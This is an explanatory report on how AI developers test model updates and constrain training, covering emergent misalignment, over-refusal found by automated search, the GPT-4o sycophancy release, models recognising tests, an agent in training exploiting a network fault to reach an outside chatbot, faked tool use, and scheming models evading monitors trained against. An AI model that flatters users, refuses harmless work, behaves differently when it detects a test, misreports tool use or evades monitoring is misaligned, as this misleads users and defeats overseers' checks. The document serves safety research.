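The weakness of acceptance tests is their choice of prompts, not the number of answers they sample. If a model gives 800 clean answers to eight questions, its misalignment rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%, but this puts no limit on the rate when a cue is present. If the prompts included the right cue and the true rate were 22.3%, 12 answers would have a 95% chance of including a misaligned one.

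Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue. But a company that fine-tunes models for customers has the data, even if it doesn't know which parts are bad. It could automatically rewrite its standard test questions to match the format and subject matter of each customer's examples. Testing has an advantage here because the company can add a new context to a test without retraining the model, whereas a constraint needs the context before training starts.

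Even a carefully designed test can mislead if the training data have odd surface features. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Searching for cues

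Models also pick up accidental cues from normal training. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, which, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. They argue that post-training combines many separate datasets, and that a model can learn to link a behaviour to the style of one dataset instead of to the situations that call for it. They traced several failures of Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to patterns in that data.

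Their search tool, SURF, looks for such cues without access to a model's weights:

1. The developer describes a failure, such as refusing a harmless request.
2. SURF combines up to five features, such as a language or a topic, and has a language model write a prompt with all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts per round.
3. The target model answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
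4. Features from the highest-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round.

After up to 20 rounds, Murray and colleagues examined the 75 best prompts for each model. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 75 made the model refuse a harmless request, compared with only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet refused to write ordinary PHP code, citing the code's financial vocabulary, which included "invoice" and "voucher".

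These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often users see such failures. But the failures weren't chance results. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, most types of failure still occurred in tens of percent of cases.

In an acceptance test, a developer could run a search like this on the candidate and then give the same prompts to the old model. Failures that only the candidate shows would be side effects. The developer should also search the old model for failures and check whether the candidate fixes them, because searching only the candidate makes it look worse by comparison.

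### Updates after approval

An acceptance test applies to one fixed set of weights. If the weights change later, the developer needs a reason to think the result still holds. This already matters when customers fine-tune a tested model. It would matter much more under continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users, many with a legitimate purpose, object when it refuses a request. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, without any attack, and after six months the original test results no longer show which requests it will refuse.

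Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, consider it infeasible to retest a model after every change when updates are frequent and differ between users. The programming benchmark in the Nemotron work took about 40 GPU-hours per candidate, so running it daily on 1,000 personalised models would take 40,000 GPU-hours a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose letting copies of a system learn from many simulated histories before release, to map how its behaviour could change, and then forecasting how each deployed copy will change.

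More thorough testing before release can't close the gap completely. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no amount of testing based only on a model's inputs and outputs can certify how it will behave after a later weight update. They don't claim that updates commonly cause sudden failures in ordinary training. When they gave a standard Llama model with 3 billion weights a single training step on harmless data, its share of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench barely changed from 97.5%. The share for a standard Mistral-7B fell from 85.2% to between 78.6% and 85.1%, depending on the data.

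Constraints have a practical advantage here because a developer can apply one at every update without running a full test each time. But the protection may last only while the constraint is in use. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, which then appeared after a little more training without the penalty. A developer who releases the weights can't make others use the constraint when they train the model further.

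The Oxford Martin researchers suggest a drift bound as a possible compromise. If a deployed model moved more than a set distance from the version that passed its tests, it would have to be evaluated again. This would avoid many tests, but the distance has to reflect the behaviour that matters. If the developer measures it on a reference set, the rule has the same gaps as that set.

### Whether certified regions escape these problems

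Certified regions solve part of the problem of later updates. The guarantee from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues covers every later update that ends inside the region, even one trained on data that an attacker chose. It doesn't conflict with the theorem from Bakman and colleagues, because the guarantee's proof uses the model's weights and not just its answers.

Constraining the weights to a region doesn't solve the problem of uncovered inputs. In the two-weight model, a region that limits the change in output on (1, 0) to 0.1 keeps the first weight between 0.9 and 1.1 but doesn't limit the second. A later update could raise the second weight to 100 and stay inside the region, changing the output on (0, 1) from 1 to 100.

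Protecting new behaviours also leaves less room for later learning. To preserve both the old task and a new one, the developer must keep the weights where their regions overlap. If one region allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other allows 1.05 to 1.25, only values from 1.05 to 1.1 satisfy both. Each further region either shrinks this range or leaves it unchanged.

The guarantee can also fail without any change to the weights if the model later receives inputs that differ from those used to build or test it, a problem called distribution shift. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that AI systems can also learn by storing notes and reading them in later sessions. These notes become part of the model's input, so a certified model can behave differently as its notes build up.

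*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It certifies a region around a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions) that is safe in its original task. If a later task contains a different hazard, the developer still has to test for it.

### Held-out contexts that would settle the comparison

The experiment proposed earlier needs test data that none of its four procedures had seen, and a random split of the examples isn't enough for this. If coding-style prompts appear in both halves, the experiment can't show what happens in a context that everyone forgot. The researchers should instead hold out whole kinds of context, including:

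- ordinary questions rewritten in the format or subject matter of the update's training data
- harmless questions built from keywords in that data, as Ko and colleagues did
- prompts found by a search such as SURF, with the same search budget for every model
- the original tests, repeated after giving every released model the same harmless fine-tuning without any safeguard

The most informative comparison is between constrained and unconstrained candidates that passed the same test. If the constrained candidates do better in the held-out contexts, the protection extends beyond the reference set, as supporters of projections expect. If they do worse, the constraint is probably pushing changes into places the test doesn't cover, as in the two-weight model.

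The researchers should also vary whether the constraint and the test use the same kinds of context. Suppose a developer has examples from ten contexts. Using all ten for both safeguards gives each the widest coverage, but then the test can't show whether the constraint works in contexts it wasn't built from. Building the constraint from seven and testing on all ten would show that, but it would leave three contexts unprotected during training.

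Any list researchers write in advance will miss some contexts. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after the model took unwanted actions, then built adversarial tests from the observed failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in production. Such tests can cover contexts that nobody predicted, but only after something has gone wrong in them.

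## Failures that pass the check unnoticed

A test can also miss a failure on the kinds of input it does include. The failure may be too rare to turn up in the sample, an average score may hide it, or the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. More test examples help with rare failures but not with the other two problems.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations contain no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, with 95% confidence:

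$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes 1,000 test conversations without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Even rates this low can produce many failures in a popular product. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 1.5 million failures a week, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 5,000.

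The bound assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would also raise about 30 false alarms in 300,000 conversations. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, those conversations would contain about three real failures, so people would have to read the flagged answers to tell which are real.

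Comparing two models takes far more data. If an update raises a failure rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a developer needs about 2.4 million conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

Developers can test fewer conversations if they know where failures concentrate. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and 1% of conversations account for 90% of the failures. The rate in that 1% is then 90 in 100,000, so a sample of about 3,300 of those conversations would have a 95% chance of containing a failure. The developer can then reweight the results to estimate the overall rate. This doesn't help with a new kind of failure in conversations that everyone thought were harmless.

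### Negative flips behind a steady average

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) counted negative flips in updates to several open models that are now old. For each update, they trained the same kind of LoRA adapter on the old and new base models and compared the answers item by item. They divided negative flips by all test items, but the last column below divides by the items the old model got right, to match the earlier definition.

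| Update | Task | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag (common sense) | 72.7 | 72.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA (physical common sense) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 15.5 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | School maths | 24.5 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | School maths | 26.7 | 29.9 | 43.4 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8 | 78.0 | 4.4 |

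Llama 2's accuracy on HellaSwag was 0.2 points higher than Llama 1's, but 10.3% of all items went from right to wrong, while 10.4% went from wrong to right. In maths, Llama 2 solved about a third more problems than Llama 1 but failed on more than a third of those Llama 1 had solved. A user who relied on the old model for particular problems could easily think the update had made it worse.

These updates replaced the whole base model, so ordinary fine-tuning of one model probably causes fewer flips. Some flips also happen by chance rather than because of the update. To estimate how many, a developer could retrain the old version with a different random seed and count the answers that change.

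Sheng and Lu later looked for warning signs that an item would regress and concluded that there is no universal one. A developer therefore has to compare the two models on every item, not just the vulnerable ones. Even then, the flip rate counts all flips equally, although a lost refusal may matter far more than a lost trivia answer.

### Simulating deployment

Most safety tests use prompts that researchers wrote or selected because they are difficult. Such prompts show what a model can do under pressure but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an alternative that OpenAI developed:

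1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind, and use it to estimate how often the candidate will misbehave after release.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

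They applied this to releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to inventing the results of tool calls. They compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

When a misbehaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. These figures cover only the nine kinds of disallowed content for which both forecasts existed. Over all 20 kinds, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

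The gap is less certain than the percentages make it look, because they stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. Those prompts never drew such content from any of the models, so the scores were zero before and after each update and gave no sign of a change. Without these three cases, the challenging prompts were right 7 times out of 10. The extremism result still points to a weakness of such tests, because the prompts drew out nothing while the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

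Predicting the size of a change was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have come much closer.

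Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated setup and the real product. Old conversations were a reasonable substitute for new ones. If the setup had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the systems used to generate replies, which they have since fixed.

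The forecasts were also slightly less blind than a developer's would be before a release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation afterwards but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The rates forecast before release didn't clearly beat those estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The final analysis gives p = 0.047, but it includes a correction made after the outcomes were known, so Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation.

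The simulation can also be used to look for failures that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that their search reliably notices a new kind only if it occurs at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. They conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.0004% for the same sample, but that rule is for failures the grader would recognise from a single example.

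Breaking the results down by type matters here as much as it does for test questions, because a total can hide a large rise in one type of failure. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the combined rate of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour rose by about 19%, but false statements about tools more than tripled, from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies. Needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18 per 100,000.

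Simulation is hardest for agents, because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on real systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. When another model tried to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The error rate was 11.6% when the imitating model lacked this information.

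Each simulated ChatGPT conversation contains only one new reply, so it can't reveal failures that develop gradually over a long exchange. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but long agent tasks may be different. OpenAI says elsewhere that tests should match real tasks in length as well as content.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well in a test because it has worked out that it is being tested. Collecting more answers doesn't solve this. If a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it doesn't recognise as tests, but recognises 99% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in them, the measured rate will approach 0.01% rather than 1% as the sample grows.

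Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. In tests of alignment, discussion of the oversight process appeared in the model's reasoning in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

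*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found weaker but still substantial recognition with a different mix of tests and real conversations. It measured recognition by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Models released since then are probably even better at recognizing tests.

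Transcripts carry traces of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated conversations with Claude models as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models. Replacing up to nine of the final messages didn't remove the difference. If a developer runs a deployment simulation on another company's conversations, the earlier replies could therefore reveal that it is a test. OpenAI's main experiments avoided most of this problem by using conversations with its own earlier models.

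A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. But they cite experiments in which researchers changed activations linked to test recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed, so the concern isn't purely theoretical. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it believes its actions have no consequences.

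Even when an acceptance test compares two models on the same prompts, the result is misleading if the update changes how often the model recognises a test. Suppose the old model recognises 20% of tests and the candidate recognises 80%. Both misbehave 5% of the time when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. The measured misbehaviour rate falls from 4% to 1%, so the candidate passes easily, although it is no safer than the old one in real use. The developer should therefore measure recognition in both models before trusting an improvement.

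### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

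The candidate did well overall in offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive and the testers' concerns were subjective.

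The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The old model was a useful safeguard even after the test had missed the problem, though users had the faulty model for several days.

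OpenAI had measured whether people liked the model's replies, and people can like replies that are bad for them. Rarity does not explain well why the tests missed the flattery, since it was common enough for OpenAI to notice within days. Nor does the model recognising that it was being tested, since the A/B test used real conversations. A search of simulated replies might have caught the problem, but only if its designers had counted flattery as misbehaviour.

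OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing problems with personality, honesty or reliability to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when the numbers look good, and planned to let users opt in to early testing. These changes make sense, but OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates felt slightly off to testers and turned out to be fine, so it's hard to know how many good updates a veto by testers would block.

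### Reviews at each stage of release

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI describes how it now divides a model's path to the public into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

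Before employees use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of past work with Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before a public release, it runs more tests and reviews the warnings its monitoring systems raised during internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

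Internal use can reveal problems that a fixed test misses, because employees give the model a large amount of real work. If 3,000 employees each had 20 conversations a day, they would have 300,000 conversations in five days, enough for a 95% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. But employees at an AI company use models differently from the public and are unlikely to have many conversations about a personal crisis. Internal use also carries risks, since the model can access the company's source code and internal messages.

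Using a model more helps only if someone notices its failures. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

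OpenAI also wants reviews to begin before training is complete. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argues that developers of the most advanced models should need structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. The company says it hasn't yet reached its goal of full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation.

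### How a constraint fails without an alarm

A constraint also produces numbers, such as the size of a penalty or how far the reference outputs have moved. Good values show that training followed the constraint, but not that the constraint protected the right behaviour. In two earlier examples, a safety penalty almost eliminated movement in seven layers while the model stayed unsafe, and null-space leakage built up over thousands of edits. Researchers found both problems by measuring something outside the constraint.

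Rare failures are especially easy to miss with a KL penalty. Suppose an update raises the probability of a dangerous answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is only about 0.00007. Lowering the probability of "yes" from 90% to 89% and raising "no" from 10% to 11% gives about 0.0005, nearly eight times as much. A penalty weak enough to allow small changes in wording will therefore do little to prevent a tenfold rise in the probability of a rare dangerous answer.

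A constraint can also weaken without anyone changing its settings. Suppose a new task pulls a weight upwards with a force of 0.1, and a penalty of ½Δ² resists the change Δ. Training settles at Δ = 0.1. If the developer adds three more training signals of equal force in the same direction, it settles at 0.4, even though the penalty's strength hasn't changed. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, where new reward signals diluted the influence of the main one. A hard limit with an adjustable multiplier would push back harder in this situation, as long as its reference set included sycophantic replies.

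A model's ability to recognise tests can affect constraints as well. If the reference set consists of standard benchmark questions, a penalty preserves behaviour on prompts the model can recognise as tests. Behaviour in ordinary conversations is then less constrained, and an acceptance test built from similar questions wouldn't reveal changes there. Random samples of real conversations would be better for both the penalty and the acceptance test.

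Even a constraint aimed directly at negative flips can fail. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter to copy the new model where the adapter was right and the old model where the adapter was wrong. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% of all items to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. But for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. The rise may be chance, but the developers still needed to test the finished model to find out that the method hadn't helped.

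Failures of testing can also go unnoticed, as the GPT-4o release showed. But a test can include a forecast of how often the model will misbehave, which the developer can later compare with the rate in real use. Williams and colleagues found their 21-fold error this way. A low penalty doesn't predict any particular failure rate, so the developer can't check it against real use in the same way.

### What would show which failures are commoner

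Public cases can't show whether failures of tests or of constraints go unnoticed more often. Companies sometimes explain why a release test missed a problem. But when a constraint fails, the result looks like ordinary damage from training, and outsiders may not know there was a constraint.

A developer could learn more by investigating every serious failure found after release in the same way:

- Repeat the conversation many times, and estimate how often such failures occur in real use. If the original test would have contained fewer than three on average, rarity could explain the miss.
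- Check the old test results item by item. If related answers had got worse while the average passed, the average hid the problem.
- Put the same request in the format of the test. If the failure disappears, the model may have recognised the test, or the format itself may have changed its behaviour.
- Measure how far the update moved the model's outputs on the failed conversation and on the reference set. If they moved a lot on the first and hardly at all on the second, the constraint missed the problem.

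This covers only failures that someone eventually notices. To estimate the rest, researchers could build models with known faults, such as a harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 or once in 100,000 conversations, and give them to a testing team that doesn't know which models are faulty. For constraints, they could train models with and without the constraint on data known to cause a particular fault, and count how often the fault appears despite the constraint.

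Comparing two ways of finding failures gives another estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose testing finds 30 failures, monitoring finds 20, and 10 of these are found by both. Testing then finds half of the failures that monitoring finds. If it also finds half of all failures, there are about 60 in total. Testing and monitoring together find 40 different failures, so about 20 remain undiscovered. This method, which ecologists use to count wild animals, assumes that the two searches are independent. If testing and monitoring tend to miss the same failures, the true number is higher.

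## Whether one measure can both steer training and judge the result

When a developer trains a model against a measure of unwanted behaviour, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the measure doesn't pick up. Testing the model with the same measure can't show which of the two happened.

### Training against a detector or rejecting with it

MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that a detector of bad models is useful for rejecting them but nearly useless once training has optimised against it. Suppose 10% of a developer's candidate models are bad, and a detector passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If the developer uses the detector only to reject finished models, the good models that pass make up 85.5% of all candidates and the bad models that pass make up 2%,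 so 2.3% of the accepted models are bad.

Suppose the developer also adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the detector. The easiest way for a bad model to avoid the penalty may be a small weight change that hides the problem. If this training leads bad candidates to pass 90% of the time, 9.5% of accepted models are bad, almost the same share as with no test.

MacDermott compares this to trying to find a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence works, because few people who don't speak French can do it on the spot. The test fails if the sentence and the prize are advertised in advance, because anyone can then look up the translation.

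The argument depends on how training changes the candidates, and MacDermott acknowledges that nobody can be sure of this. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training against a detector may also produce fewer bad models. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

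Training against the detector usually lowers the first fraction on the right, because bad models learn to pass, but it may raise the second. The table continues the example, with 95% of good candidates passing throughout.

| Use of the detector | Bad candidates | Bad candidates that pass | Bad models among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to reject | 10% | 20% | 2.3% |
| In training, which only hides the problem | 10% | 90% | 9.5% |
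| In training, which also halves the number of bad candidates | 5% | 90% | 4.7% |
| In training, which also removes nine in ten bad candidates | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

Training against the detector is better in this case only if it cuts the share of bad candidates from 10% to below about 2.4%. The reply suggests that this is most likely early in training, when a weak model can't easily fake the test and its values may still be easy to change. Training against monitors has produced more honest models in some of the studies that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects, and better-hidden misbehaviour in others, such as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

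### Retrying is also optimisation

Rejection looks harmless because it doesn't change any weights. But a developer who keeps training new candidates until one passes is also searching for a model that passes. Suppose the training process produces only bad candidates, each with a 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten passes is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

and the model that passes is certain to be bad.

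MacDermott's calculation treats each retry as an independent draw with the same known chance of success. In practice, developers often change a few settings and run the same process again, so a failure is evidence that the process itself is faulty. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 10% of the candidates are bad, as before, or that all of them are. If the first candidate passes, it has about a 20% chance of being bad. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has about a 60% chance of being bad. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* therefore recommends using failures to identify and drop bad training ideas.

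*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* considers models that scheme, or secretly work against their developers. Suppose 60% of candidates are good, 30% scheme in ways a monitor detects, and 10% scheme in ways it doesn't. If the developer makes one attempt and keeps the old model after a failure, the chance of deploying an undetected schemer is 10%. If the developer retries until a candidate passes, the chance is 10 in 70, or 14%. Training that removed detectable scheming and changed nothing else would also result in a 14% chance.

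To keep the risk from rising above 10%, training against the monitor would also have to increase the ratio of good models to undetected schemers. The ratio must grow by a factor of at least

$$1 + \frac{P(\text{detected schemer})}{P(\text{good})}$$

which is 1.5 in this example. The factor grows as the monitor catches more candidates. A high rate of detected scheming is therefore a reason to be more careful about training it away, even though it also provides more examples to train on.

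### Reusing test data

A bad candidate can pass because the test measures the wrong thing, or because it got lucky on the test examples. Statistical methods can limit the risk from luck. If a developer plans at most ten attempts and accepts a 5% overall chance of passing a bad candidate by luck, each test can have an error rate of 0.5%. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows that dividing the allowed error this way works even if the developer chooses each new candidate after seeing the earlier results. The error rate must hold at every attempt regardless of earlier results, and using new test examples each time is one way to ensure this.

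Reusing the same examples can break that condition, even if nobody sees them. In a version of Lu's example, the test is one task drawn secretly from 100, and each of 100 candidates can do exactly one of the tasks, a different one for each candidate. At the start, every candidate has a 1% chance of passing. But each failure rules out a task, so after 99 failures the last candidate is certain to pass.

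The risk is easier to limit if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed and stops at the first pass. The total chance of a lucky pass is then at most the sum of the candidates' chances before any testing, which is 10% for the first ten candidates in the example. Detailed scores increase the risk because they reveal more about the test examples, so the developer has more ways to fit the model to those examples.

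In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a repair for this problem, the reusable holdout. The developer can inspect the training data freely, but only an algorithm can read the held-out data. When the developer asks for a candidate's accuracy, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, return the training result. This reveals very little about the held-out examples. (The algorithm adds some randomness to the threshold so that the choice itself reveals less.)
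3. If they differ by more, return the held-out result with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering until the developer collects new data.

With a threshold of 2 points, the method returns 85% for a candidate that scores 85% on the training data and 84% on the held-out data. If the held-out score is 79%, the method might return 78.6%, which is that score with noise added. The method comes from privacy research, where noise keeps a published statistic from revealing much about any one person.

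None of this helps if the test measures the wrong thing. Lu makes the difference explicit by adding an allowance, b, to the kind of acceptance rule described earlier:

$$\bar Y > \tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Ȳ is the average measured gain on m new examples, each scored between −1 and 1, τ is the required gain, and δ is the accepted error rate. The allowance b covers how far the measure may overstate the real gain. At δ = 0.05, the last term falls from 0.077 with 1,000 examples to 0.024 with 10,000, but b stays the same. Training against the measure can increase b, and the developer needs evidence from outside the test to know by how much.

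### The case for training on model internals

Some researchers think the warnings against training on detectors are too strong, especially for detectors that read a model's activations. Many such detectors come from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A common kind is the probe, a small classifier used to detect a concept such as deception in the activations.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda observes that all training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train on ratings of a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept that but forbid training on internals. Internals might also reveal things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched.

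Nanda expects these methods to work best when the model has an easy alternative to cheating. Defeating the safeguard then only has to be harder than learning to do the task as intended. If the model can do the task well only by defeating the safeguard, the safeguard has to be extremely robust. Preventing emergent misalignment may be one of the easier cases, because a model can learn a narrow behaviour without becoming harmful in general. Nanda is more worried about developers who keep refitting a probe while they train against it, since this could eventually make the model unreadable with any probe.

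The main objection to training on a model's internals is that interpretability should be kept for the final test. In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen argues that developers need a detector that training hasn't affected. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but one who trains on internals may have no independent check left. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda replies that "internals" covers many techniques, and that training against one may leave others intact. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test.

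Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in their use. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers should see what each training example would teach a model and choose which lessons to keep, instead of training, testing and adjusting by trial and error. As a compromise that preserves an independent check, it suggests using fast tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test. Goodfire acknowledges that many of the tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent that test can be.

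Keeping a detector out of training also takes constant care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes mistakes that exposed models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the training signal. One technical error affected both Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer could therefore wrongly believe that it had kept a detector out of training.

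### Steering with some data and judging with the rest

The strongest case for using both safeguards comes from Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* defines them by the requirement

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here D is the data, a is the training algorithm, and a(D) is the model it returns. The function g measures unwanted behaviour and is positive when the model exceeds the limit. The probability that the algorithm returns a model that exceeds the limit must be at most δ.

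The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, look for a candidate that does the task well and will probably pass the test in step 3.
3. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unwanted behaviour.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

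Step 2 is an in-training constraint, and step 3 is an acceptance test that doesn't rely on the prediction in step 2 being right.

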